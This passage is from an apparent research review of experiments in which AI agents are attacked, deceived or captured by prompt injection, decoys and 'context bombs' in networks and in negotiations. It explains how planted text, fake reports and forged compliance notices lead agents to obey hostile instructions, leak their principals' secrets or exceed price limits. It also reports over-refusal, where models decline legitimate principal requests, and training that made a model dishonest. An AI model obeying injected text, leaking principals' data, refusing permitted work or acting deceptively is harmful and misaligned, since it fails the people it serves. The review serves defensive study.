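| Heckel | Agent acted on a planted message | 16.5 of 27 trials |
| Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, single techniques | Agent recorded false information or behaved as the defender intended | 55% to 68% on average, depending on the model |
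| Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, whole attacks | Agent failed to break in | 33 of 33 runs |
| Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning | Injection compromised the agent | 128 of 140 attempts |

The Mantis counterstrike is the clearest evidence of capture, because the software confirmed each takeover by running a test command on the agent's machine. The single-technique results of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues are weaker evidence, because another language model judged success and a false claim counted once it entered the agent's notes, even if it never changed what the agent did.

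The defence's perfect score against whole attacks measures how well it protected the target and doesn't show that the defender gained control of the agent. With ten items planted on each of 11 practice machines, PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, never got in. But without the planted items, it gained initial access in only 14 of 33 runs, and never on four of the machines. The defence therefore made a large difference on seven machines, while the results from the other four provide little evidence of its effect.

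### Principals that took precautions

The principals in the Mantis experiment took few precautions. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that a principal could isolate the agent's machine, tell the agent about known decoys or filter out familiar injections. The other experiments tested several such measures.

The easiest defense is to warn the agents. Heckel repeated the trials after telling the agents that scan results might contain an injection. The table gives successes out of three before and after the warning.

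| Planted message | GPT-4o | Llama 3 405B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to stop | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| Direct command | 3, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 |
| False lead | 3, then 3 | 1.5, then 0 | 2, then 2 |

The warning led GPT-4o to reject the command but not the false lead, and Llama to reject the false lead but not the command. Mistral continued to act on both. A principal could not have known in advance which message its agent would still act on.

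Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent more help against the defender's planted items. The items worked 84% of the time against an unprepared agent and 78% against one that could consult relevant passages from the researchers' paper. Telling the agent to avoid the techniques reduced the rate to 1%, but the agent also rejected 94% of harmless material, which would make it nearly useless. A majority vote among several detectors did better overall, reducing the rate to 14% with false alarms on 25% of harmless items.

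Even 14% can be too high if the agent meets many traps. The researchers calculate the chance that it falls for at least one of ten as

1 − (1 − 0.1419)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 78%

This assumes that the agent's chance of spotting each trap is independent of the others. An agent that recognises one trap may recognise others like it, which would make the true figure lower. The researchers' conclusion that no precaution was effective also seems too strong. When a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent could consult the paper, the planted items worked 49% of the time, and the agent raised false alarms on only 8% of harmless items.

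A principal can also put checks outside the model. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning built four layers of protection for CAI. The first runs the agent in an isolated, disposable environment. The second inspects web replies before the model reads them. The third stops the agent from saving suspicious scripts, and the fourth checks its inputs and outputs, partly using AI. With all four in place, none of the 140 attacks succeeded, and the average delay was about 12 milliseconds.

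That result shows that the layers stop attacks their designers had already studied. Some filters look for particular phrases or command patterns, which an opponent could change, and the researchers call the protection fragile. Such a filter would also have little to detect in a plausible false claim that contains no command.

Isolation is a more general defense because it limits what the opponent gains from a capture. Heckel kept the agent's control program separate from the machine that ran its commands, so an opponent who captured that machine would not automatically obtain the principal's instructions.

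Attacking agents can also learn to recognise decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) describes one that does this and adapts its behaviour. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time with a list of telltale signs and 19% without it. Decoys that owners build themselves would presumably be harder to recognise this way.

These experiments tested human supervision less than any other precaution. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues assume that nobody can step in during a run, and argue that forcing a person to do so would be a success for the defender because it removes the agent's speed advantage. A security company may not mind working more slowly, but its supervisor would need to see the raw text that the agent receives, since both Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* use formatting that hides planted text on screen.

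### Practice targets and newer models

All four works used practice machines or small test set-ups. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that practice targets tend to overstate what agents can do in real networks. It is less clear whether they also overstate how easily a target can capture an agent. A real network gives its owner more places to plant text, but the agent may visit many genuine services before it reaches a decoy. Practice exercises also reward an agent for pursuing every apparent weakness, a habit the decoys exploit.

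The agents were simple too. Heckel points out that an agent whose early scans follow a fixed script might never pass the planted message to a model. Software that condenses scan results into a standard format could also remove the message, although if a model does the condensing, it may be vulnerable too.

The most serious limitation is the age of the models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in mid-2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of any of these four experiments on 2026 models. A repeat would be feasible, since Mantis and the tools and practice machines from *Cloak, Honey, Trap* are publicly available. For now, the 95% figure describes only agents from 2024. The same injections may well succeed less often today, because Pasquini and colleagues report that developers increasingly train and build models and agents to resist injected instructions.

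Researchers have responded with methods that don't depend on injection. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), the target offers a program that the agent seems to need for its mission. If the agent downloads and runs the program, the target's owner gains control of the agent's machine. The paper describes this as particularly reliable in the situations tested. The method builds on Heckel's false lead, which GPT-4o followed even after a warning. *Say Shibboleth* mentions a later system, BlackSea, that also takes over the attacker's machine through booby-trapped files, and notes that such methods can't generally be used because they can amount to hacking back.

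An owner who wants to avoid that problem can settle for information about the principal. In *Say Shibboleth*, a decoy service asks the agent for a piece of writing, such as a record of a proposed change, before it releases fake credentials. From the writing style and any model name the agent gave, the researchers identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time. In a separate test, they used the way agents handled delays and masked passwords to identify which of four control programs was running them, and were right in 92% of runs. Agents told to give a false name still revealed useful clues through their writing. Knowing the model would help an owner choose a more effective attack, as the Mantis paper had already suggested.

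Owners may also want the agent's instructions. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up a decoy server that used injections to expose AI attackers and then asked them for their instructions. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) suggests that direct questions no longer work well. In a preliminary study, three of four versions of a captured agent disclosed nothing of substance when questioned in plain language, including one that had not been told to keep secrets. When the researchers presented the same questions as routine operations on an industrial device, all four gave information away. They attribute the difference to secrecy rules that cover what an agent says in conversation but not what it writes into a form or a device. If so, a principal who tells an agent to keep its mandate private would need the rule to cover every field the agent fills in.

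## Experiments with decoys and false information in hostile networks

The owner of a network can defeat an intruding agent without capturing it, by getting it to stop, spend its effort on worthless targets or leave the valuable ones alone. Owners have long planted decoys to do this to human intruders. Some decoys, called canaries, raise an alarm when someone touches them.

Two companies that sell security products published large tests of decoys against AI models in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Tracebit, which sells canaries, found that false information could make agents abandon real targets. Horizon3.ai found that decoys did not draw models away from real weaknesses. Experiments by university researchers help explain the difference.

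### Text that stops the agent

In an early study, Tracebit ran ten models through 951 attacks on a test account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator access. Canaries raised the alarm first in 95.9% of runs, but typically only eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) describes an attempt to stop the agent as well as detect it. A context bomb is a short text about a subject the model refuses to deal with, planted in a canary. When the agent reads it, either the model declines to continue or the company serving the model cuts the agent off. The agent has usually read tens of thousands of tokens by then, and most texts that provoke a refusal on their own don't provoke one after that much other text. Tracebit tested many candidates in a small simulation and kept the ones that still worked.

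The main test used an AWS account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. The agents started with low-level access and instructions to explore fully, achieve as much as they could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible. Five models made 152 runs, some in a clean account and the rest in an identical account that also contained a context bomb.

| What the agent achieved | Clean account | With context bomb |
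|---|---:|---:|
| Administrator access | 57% of runs | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one attack path | 91% | 15% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of clean runs and in none of the runs with the bomb. Kimi K2.6 gained it least often in clean runs and was also the least affected by the bomb. Tracebit concludes that the strongest agents "fall the hardest". But a refusal depends on a model's safety training and its provider's filters, and is a poor measure of how well the model judges evidence. Tracebit also matched the subject of the text to the model, whereas a network's owner would have to guess which model was attacking or plant several texts.

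An attacker could respond by using a model modified to remove its refusals. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, from September, reports a new text that doesn't rely on refusals and stopped both Qwen3.8-27B and a version modified this way. The modification also seems to have made the model a worse attacker. In 82 runs, modified versions gained administrator access 2.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the original.

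### A false report about the real targets

In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested traps that mislead the agent. Seven models made 773 runs in AWS, each with a two-hour limit. The baseline account already contained ordinary canaries. Tracebit added nine new techniques, separately and all together, and counted how many of nine objectives, such as reaching protected data, each agent completed. It excluded runs that ended in refusals or technical failures, so its figures measure the effect of deception more directly than the July figures do.

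With all nine techniques in place, the average number of objectives reached per run fell by 91%, from 2.48 to 0.23. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, describes this as a cut in attack success. The share of runs that reached any objective fell somewhat less, by 81%, from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70.

Some techniques mainly slowed agents down. One drew them into cracking encryption in stages, which increased GLM 5.3's average time to reach its first objective from 4 minutes to 31. The model still reached at least one objective in all ten runs, as it did without the technique.

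Tracebit had a much larger effect when it planted a fake penetration-test report that labelled real targets as canaries. With this report alone, the number of runs that reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 across GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Some agents accepted the report's warnings and stopped early, without attacking targets they could have exploited.

The planted report probably works because an agent can't check it safely. The agent can test most claims about a system by trying them, but trying a suspected canary may set off the alarm. Tracebit had already found in an early study that warning agents about possible deception made them less likely to reach the worst outcomes. Cox (2026) pointed out in *Context bombs* that defenders can't use this finding directly, because they don't write the attacker's instructions. A planted report lets defenders warn the agent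 anyway and choose which targets the warning covers.

The effect varied greatly between models. With all nine techniques in place, OpenAI's Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, Claude Opus in 3 of 10 and GLM in 2 of 10. The other four models reached none in their 40 combined runs. By Tracebit's averages, the seven models completed roughly 16 objectives in total, about 11 of them by Astra, so the overall average of 0.23 is too low for Astra and too high for the other models as a group.

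Astra succeeded, but its average run took 81 minutes instead of 9, completed 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4, and cost $21.77 instead of $5.55. These sums would hardly deter a serious attacker, who could also make many attempts. At Opus's success rate of 3 in 10, five independent runs would have an 83% chance of at least one success. But each run would also give the canaries another chance to raise an alarm.

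### Bait in a questionnaire

Horizon3.ai's researchers used a test originally designed for people. Kahlhofer and colleagues (2024), in *Honeyquest*, showed participants snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web-server replies. Participants marked lines they would exploit and lines they took for traps. If L is the set of deceptive lines in a snapshot and A<sub>Ex</sub> is the set of lines that the participant marked for exploitation, the participant fell for the trap when

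L ∩ A<sub>Ex</sub> ≠ ∅

In other words, one exploit mark on one deceptive line was enough.

In *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave 174 of these snapshots to 21 models from ten providers. They recorded 10,962 decisions, which matches three answers from each model to each snapshot. Their company's white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*, summarises the results.

| Measure | 21 models | 47 people |
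|---|---:|---:|
| Fell for a trap | 78.5% | 37% |
| Identified a real weakness | 77.6% | 44% |
| Change in attacks on a real weakness when a trap was present | No significant change (+9.9%) | −22% |

The models fell for far more traps than people did, but they also found more of the real weaknesses. Traps distracted people from the real weaknesses, while models tended to mark both.

Recognising a trap did little to help models avoid it. When a model voiced suspicion of a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked one 73.4% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Across the 21 models, how often a model recognised traps had almost no correlation with how often it fell for them (r = 0.08, p = 0.73). Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in its reasoning 98% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick only 10%, yet they fell for traps at similar rates (73% and 68%).

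The gap between recognising and avoiding traps may be smaller than these figures suggest. In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as canaries and then attacked a different planted line. It failed to recognise that line as a trap, and if the 73.4% includes many such cases, it overstates how often models attack something they believe to be fake. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 did consider that a line was "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing", and marked it. That may be a sensible answer to a questionnaire, where marking a line carries no risk.

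hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, notes that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. It could not try a password, see it fail and discard it. Nor did it have to choose between a decoy and a real weakness, because it could mark both.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on web applications containing planted fake secrets. The model did not submit a planted secret as genuine in any of 80 runs, but its instructions told it to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and to verify them. The same model had engaged with decoys in 73% of Horizon3.ai's encounters. The two results measure different things, since an agent can touch a decoy and later reject it.

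The gap does appear in live attacks, though. Roh and colleagues also tested ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In ten of its reports, ARTEX called an item a decoy or trap, but in five of those it still presented a planted secret as genuine. In one case, it decided that an administrator password was a decoy because the login failed, then reported the secret key from the same file as real. Like Kimi, it recognised one trap but was not suspicious enough of nearby items.

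### Passive bait and false statements

Live testing alone doesn't explain why Tracebit's agents abandoned real targets and Horizon3.ai's models didn't. Tracebit's October baseline already contained ordinary canaries, and agents reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs. As with the models in the questionnaire, bait beside the real targets did not keep these live agents away. Their behavior changed greatly when Tracebit added false information.

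*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in passive bait. The researchers had four models attack 15 web applications that had real, known flaws, with three attempts per model on each application. Without defences, the attacks succeeded in 29 of the 60 model–application pairs. The researchers then planted 13 fixed items based on the kinds of traps used by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues and by Mantis, and the attacks again succeeded in 29 pairs. The test didn't exactly repeat the earlier experiments, but it suggests that fixed traps that worked on agents from 2024 offer little protection against newer ones.

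Some of the 13 items contained false claims or instructions, so a false statement isn't enough by itself. Agents ignored six items that were unrelated to what they were trying at the time. They dropped five after one or two quick checks, and passed over the other two because they had better evidence from the real target. Tracebit's false report avoided all of these problems because it concerned the targets the agents were considering and was risky to check.

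Decoys can also work if they respond to the agent. Wang and colleagues' own system, AgentSnare, advertises a fake maintenance login and builds a fake computer behind it as the agent explores. If the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one to suit what the agent is looking for. Ordinary software records every invented fact, so a password found in one file still works later. The real application remained open to attack throughout, but no model broke into it.

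*AgentTrap* (2026) tested a decoy that also adapted its responses, placed next to a page with a real database flaw, and reported a more modest result.

| Live experiment | What the owner added | Success against real targets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, fixed items | 13 planted items | 29 of 60, then 29 of 60 |
| *AgentTrap* | A decoy that responds to the agent | 95.8%, then 79.2% |
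| Wang and colleagues, AgentSnare | A fake computer built as the agent explores | 29 of 60, then 0 of 60 |
| Tracebit, false report alone | A report labelling real targets as canaries | 39 of 40, then 2 of 40 |

The results therefore seem to conflict mostly because the types of deception differed. Horizon3.ai's traps added an attractive item to a list, and an agent can attack it and still attack the rest. Tracebit's report gave agents a reason to remove the real targets from the list. Nobody has yet put Tracebit's report into the questionnaire or run Horizon3.ai's bait live with the same models, so this explanation is still an inference.

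The two companies' findings about warnings are harder to reconcile. According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues point out that telling agents about decoys sharply reduced their success in Tracebit's early study, while recognising decoys made little difference in the questionnaire. A study of 130 professional security testers, cited in *Rouxii*, offers a possible explanation. The testers made less progress when told that decoys might be present, even when they couldn't identify them. A general warning may likewise make an agent too cautious about everything, including real targets. A questionnaire would not show this effect because it doesn't involve making progress through a network.

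Neither company compared its traps with simply fixing the weaknesses. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) made that comparison using a small 4-billion-parameter model and one simulated service that leaked a key. The agent stole the protected records in all 20 runs when the service leaked the key and in none of 20 when the leak was fixed. Putting a canary key where the leak had been also resulted in no thefts in 20 runs, so the canary prevented no more thefts than fixing the leak did, but it let the service identify and cut off the agent in 19 runs. This small study can't show how decoys affect stronger agents, but it shows that a low theft rate in a defended network isn't necessarily due to the decoys.

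### Whether more capable models resist better

Tracebit reported in October that more capable models were harder to deceive, and Astra's eight successes fit that finding. *AgentTrap* similarly found that a decoy designed to obtain the attacking agent's own access key worked much more often against smaller "Flash" models than against larger "Pro" ones.

Tracebit's July and October studies tested different weaknesses, so this result need not contradict the July finding that the strongest agents were the most susceptible to traps. In July, a trap worked if it provoked a refusal, and being better at hacking or reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent that. In October, Tracebit excluded refusals, and an agent could do better by questioning what it read.

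Greater capability has not protected agents from a sufficiently consistent fake environment. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into 13 of Wang and colleagues' 15 applications when they were undefended and none when AgentSnare protected them. GPT-5.4 with Rouxii, the decoy-aware attack program, broke into three undefended applications and none protected by AgentSnare. The GPT-5.4 comparison is weaker evidence because the attacker rarely succeeded even without the defence.

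Decoys may become less effective as attackers adapt. Tracebit expects its techniques to enter models' training data soon. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker could use its suspicions about decoys to decide which machines to give more of its budget, and so compromise real ones effectively. Decoys may remain useful for detecting attackers longer than for diverting them. According to Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, from November, ARTEX touched a canary in all 59 test runs, usually within five minutes.

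### What the principal gets back

A principal would probably notice a context bomb, because the run ends abruptly. Wasted effort makes a run longer and more expensive, although the principal may just think the task was difficult. A false success is harder to spot. With AgentSnare, agents made 724 valid attempts to claim they had completed the task, and 648 of those (89.5%) used evidence from the decoy.

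Roh and colleagues' system makes the deception still more convincing by sending all of an identified attacker's further traffic to a copy of the application with a fake secret inside. Without the defence, ARTEX broke into 20 of 40 real applications. With the basic version of the defence, it broke into none, but its attacks worked on the copy in 14 cases. In those cases, the agent had found a real flaw and exploited it correctly, and was wrong only about which machine it was on. Across the two sets of applications and both versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In 20 of those 30, no attack had worked even on the copy.

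An agent that believes a false report about canaries could give its principal an even less suspicious result. An agent testing a client's network for a security firm might return a careful account of the traps it had avoided, when those "traps" were the client's real weaknesses. The firm could find the mistake only by checking the targets independently.

Authorised agents can fall for bait too. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched and used a planted one instead. The service treated it as an intruder and cut it off.

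## Experiments in negotiation and marketplaces

A negotiating agent has to keep talking to its counterparty, answer some questions and eventually accept an offer or walk away, whereas an agent exploring a network can avoid anything suspicious. The negotiating agent also knows things the counterparty would like to find out. In most experiments on negotiating agents, the counterparty only writes messages and makes offers, while a neutral program runs the market.

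### Four failures in one car sale

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an agent that sells a used car for its owner. In a slightly simplified version, the owner asks $15,000, will accept no less than $12,000, and tells the agent not to reveal that minimum or that she is keen to sell. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $14,000.

The agent might reveal a private fact. If the buyer asks for the lowest price the owner would take and the agent answers $12,000, the buyer has no reason to offer more. A sale at $12,000 is within the agent's mandate but gives the buyer all of the $2,000 that the two sides could have bargained over.

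An agent selling a car for its owner might give in to pressure. A buyer offers $11,500 in cash, mentions two other cars to see that afternoon and threatens to leave, so the agent agrees to a price $500 below the owner's minimum. In Li and Shi's version, the agent also remarks that the owner seems motivated to sell, which weakens her position in any remaining negotiation.

An agent that never mentions the minimum can still reveal it through its pattern of offers. Suppose it lowers its price from $15,000 to $13,500, then to $12,750 and $12,375. Each cut is half the size of the one before. If p is the latest price, d the latest cut and r the ratio between successive cuts, prices that continue the pattern approach

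p − d × r / (1 − r) = 12,375 − 375 × 0.5 / 0.5 = $12,000

The buyer has worked out the minimum from four offers, each of which looked reasonable on its own. (A skilled negotiator can exploit the same inference by making cuts that seem to approach $13,000.)

Finally, the agent might obey an instruction hidden in the buyer's message. The buyer includes a passage that looks like a notice from the marketplace and tells the agent to accept the current offer of $12,100, and the agent accepts. The price would pass a check against the owner's minimum, even though the buyer made the decision for her.

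Of these four outcomes, only the sale at $11,500 breaks the owner's price limit. She could discover the stated minimum and the hidden instruction by reading the messages, but to discover the leak in the offers she would have to repeat the buyer's calculations.

### Loyalty and refusal in PrincipalBench

Li and Shi built PrincipalBench to test for failures like these. Each of its 75 items gives the agent a briefing with private facts, limits and positions to hold. Another language model plays a counterparty who questions and presses the agent over several turns. The items test whether the agent states secrets, makes concessions, hints at the principal's position, leaks information in documents it drafts, or leaks information about third parties. Some items contain only a reasonable request from the principal, such as summarising her own notes, so that an agent cannot score well by refusing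 everything. A program searches the transcript for the withheld facts, and a language model judges whether the agent harmed its principal.

The researchers ran 13 models on 36 of the items, five times each, under three prompts. Nine models harmed the principal in fewer than 20% of cases. GLM-4.6 did so in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%.

These scores are easy to misread, because "harm" includes refusing the principal's own requests. The three models with the highest scores rarely leaked anything.

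| | Nine lowest-harm models | Three highest-harm models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failed to carry out a legitimate request | 14% | 67% |
| Leaked a withheld fact | 12% | 3% |

The contrast was larger on 24 new items. The low-harm models that the researchers could retest leaked in 18% of cases, compared with 1% for the high-harm models, but the high-harm models failed to carry out legitimate requests in 82% of cases. A car owner who mainly wants to keep her minimum price from the buyer might therefore do better with a model that scores badly on the test, if she can tolerate an agent that often refuses to help.

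Li and Shi tried to improve loyalty with a prompt of seven ranked rules. Under these rules, the agent should treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims it cannot verify, decline questions without naming what it is withholding, keep its offers strictly inside the private limit, and hold any permitted concession in reserve. Claude Sonnet's harm rate was 19% without the rules and 22% with them in the same run. Li and Shi credit the prompt with bringing Claude Sonnet's rate to 19.4%, but that figure averages all three prompts, including the one without the rules. Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 25% to 12%, but the rules made no significant difference across the nine low-harm models. They raised harm rates among the high-harm models, with GPT-5-mini's rising from 44% to 76%.

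The rules also made agents wrongly suspicious of their own principals. On 12 items designed to check for this, an agent following the rules refused its principal nine times. When the researchers labelled each message as coming from the principal or from a third party, the refusals fell to three. The label helped even when the counterparty tried to forge it. But the principal's software has to add the label, so it would not help against an opponent who controls that software.

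### What a stated limit costs

PrincipalBench can't measure how much a principal loses from a leak, because the language model playing the buyer may fail to exploit a secret it learns. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured this loss with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which the counterparty is a program that follows fixed rules for making concessions. The program improves its offer if the agent shares useful evidence, such as a receipt, but if the agent states its principal's reservation price, the program offers exactly that price and makes no further concessions.

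Liu measures the result of a deal as

surplus = (v − r) / (v* − r)

where v is the value of the deal, r is the reservation price and v* is the best result that a faithful agent could reach. If the best possible price for the car is $14,000, selling it for $13,400 gives a surplus of 0.70. That was also the average surplus of a simple rule-based agent written for the test. When Liu added one sentence stating the reservation price and left the rest of the agent's strategy alone, its surplus fell to zero. On the car, that would be a loss of $1,400.

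Liu made the same change to two language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. In pairs of runs where both versions reached a deal and the original had kept its limit secret, the added sentence reduced surplus by about 0.3, or $600 on the car. This is close to a worst case, because the program always exploits the disclosure. Liu notes that language models acting as counterparties often fail to exploit it.

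The full test covers 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills, rents and private sales. Each situation appears with seven counterparty tactics, making 1,764 scenarios. A simulated principal answers the agent's questions and sometimes tightens its limit partway through. An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches the right outcome, which is sometimes no deal, without breaking the price limit, exceeding its authority or disclosing protected information. The rule-based agent succeeded in 92% of scenarios. Success rates for seventeen open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, ranged from 6% to 75%.

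The separate scores show that an agent can resist one kind of failure and be prone to another.

| Model | Stated the limit | Agreed to a deal beyond the limit | Followed an injected instruction | Faithful success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 2% | 1% | 25% | 75% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32% | 6% | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2% | 26% | 15% | 7% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 80% | 3% | 40% | 6% |

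Nemotron usually respected the limit but usually disclosed it to the counterparty. Gemma-4-26B-A4B kept secrets better than almost any other model but obeyed a quarter of the hidden instructions. In one case, Gemma-4-12B gave its principal's passport number and home address to the counterparty because a message imitated an automated compliance check.

A completed deal says little about loyalty. The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% of these involved at least one breach.

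Four of the seven tactics changed what the counterparty said but not its concessions. For these models, injecting hidden instructions increased the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative counterparty, and pretexts for requesting private information increased it by 4 points. False deadlines and invented legal limits had no significant effect.

That result may not extend to people, who can adapt their pressure to the agent. Liu's program took its messages from templates, while Li and Shi warn that a human opponent can build rapport or try unusual arguments. Journalists in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

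### Training agents to be loyal

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) tested a broader kind of leak. An opposing model that has not seen the principal's private facts reads the agent's reply and tries to infer them. The leakage score is the proportion of private information the model recovers, weighted by how damaging each fact is. If the buyer could fully infer the car owner's minimum price (weight 3) but not her reason for selling (weight 1), the score would be 3/4.

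Another part of the test gives the agent a decision to make, such as which investment to recommend, and mixes manipulated material into the evidence. The agent should choose what the clean evidence supports. The whole collection contains 10,298 examples.

Huang and colleagues trained three small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. For negotiation, the reward was task progress minus half the leakage score, so a model could not do well by saying nothing. For decisions, the models were rewarded for making the right choice and giving reasons based on clean evidence.

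| Model | Leakage | Task progress | Correct decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 66% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 65% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 37% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 6% | 63% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 58% | 52% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 19% | 60% | 66% |

Training reduced leakage without making the models less useful, and most of the reduction remained against an opponent they had not trained against. Training also did not seem to teach them to lie, since false or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, at similar rates before and after. When the trained models leaked information, they typically did so by adding a supporting fact that nobody had requested. However, the scores cover only single replies, and a long negotiation offers many more chances to leak.

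These results weaken Li and Shi's claim that a structural limit forces a trade-off between leaks and excessive refusals. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one that was following their seven rules. Harmful cases fell from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108 according to one judge, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 according to another. Repeating the training, adding data and using reinforcement learning did not reliably reduce both kinds of error. But on PrincipalBench, Huang and colleagues' training reduced Qwen3-4B's failures to carry out legitimate requests from 41.7% to 11.1% and its leaks from 12.0% to 10.2%. The fall in leaks is only about two cases in 108, so the main improvement was in refusals, but it did not come with an increase in leaks.

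Prompting has worked less well. When Liu gave Li and Shi's seven rules to Qwen3.5-9B, it committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 percentage points. In another trial, a program that blocked unauthorised commitments prevented nearly all of them but had no effect on disclosures, because it did not read the agent's messages. Huang and colleagues found that a prompt about loyalty reduced GPT-5.5's leakage from 19% to 16% but slightly increased Claude Opus 4.8's.

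Training agents to be tough can cause problems besides refusal. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, and found that this training contributed to dishonest behaviour. Removing it made Opus 4.8 more honest, but also "more susceptible to scammers" and worse at negotiating.

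### Limits that show in the offers

Studies of bargaining skill provide some evidence on whether agents leak information through their pattern of offers. Liu's benchmark does not score these leaks, and a test of single replies is poorly suited to finding them.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that an untrained Qwen3-30B buyer tended to open with an offer very close to its budget. A car seller who knew this could treat a first offer of $13,800 as a good estimate of the buyer's limit. The researchers trained the buyer with a reward based on how much of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost it saved. It quickly learned to open lower, but for a time its low offers caused deadlocks, until it learned to support them with persuasion. After training, it got better prices than models more than ten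 times its size.

The training was meant to get lower prices, but it also made the first offer less revealing. The reward depended on the final price and on staying within budget, so an agent that got a good price could still reveal its limit in later offers without penalty.

An agent's readiness to compromise can also reveal its budget. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), buyer agents with larger budgets settled more readily, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. Agents with smaller budgets got significantly larger discounts on the same products. A budget should determine when a buyer walks away, but here it also influenced how hard the agent bargained, which a seller can observe.

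### Hidden instructions in a market

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a 2025 simulation, tested whether dishonest sellers could take business from honest ones. One hundred customer agents searched among 300 business agents, asked questions, received proposals and made simulated payments. Some businesses tried to manipulate customers with fake credentials, invented customer numbers and reviews, warnings about competitors, or prompt injections of two strengths. Microsoft mentions six strategies but lists only these five, and the sixth condition in its chart is an unmanipulated control.

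Prompt injection led customer agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b or Qwen3-4b to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and social proof were enough to increase payments to that business from agents running on GPT-OSS-20b or Qwen3-4b. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all the attacks except the stronger prompt injections. No attack changed the choices of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.

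All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. In Liu's newer test, GPT-OSS-20b followed injected instructions in 35% of cases. That is far below the total capture in Microsoft's market, but the settings differ. The attackers there wanted a customer to choose one restaurant or tradesperson over another, while Liu's wanted private information or an unauthorised acceptance. Huang and colleagues tested more recent commercial models and found that GPT-5.5 changed some financial recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency. Claude Opus 4.8 made the wrong decision in about 12% of their manipulated cases, although some of those errors may have been ordinary mistakes.

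Negotiators also use prompt injection when they are free to choose their own tactics. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) lists prompt injection among the entrants' techniques and calls for defences against it. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a *Financial Times* story, says that Vaccaro's work covered more than 180,000 negotiations over matters such as employment contracts and leases. In one negotiation, an agent used an injection to try to get private information from its counterparty. The competition is better evidence that people will try prompt injection than of how often it works.

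### Outbargained or turned

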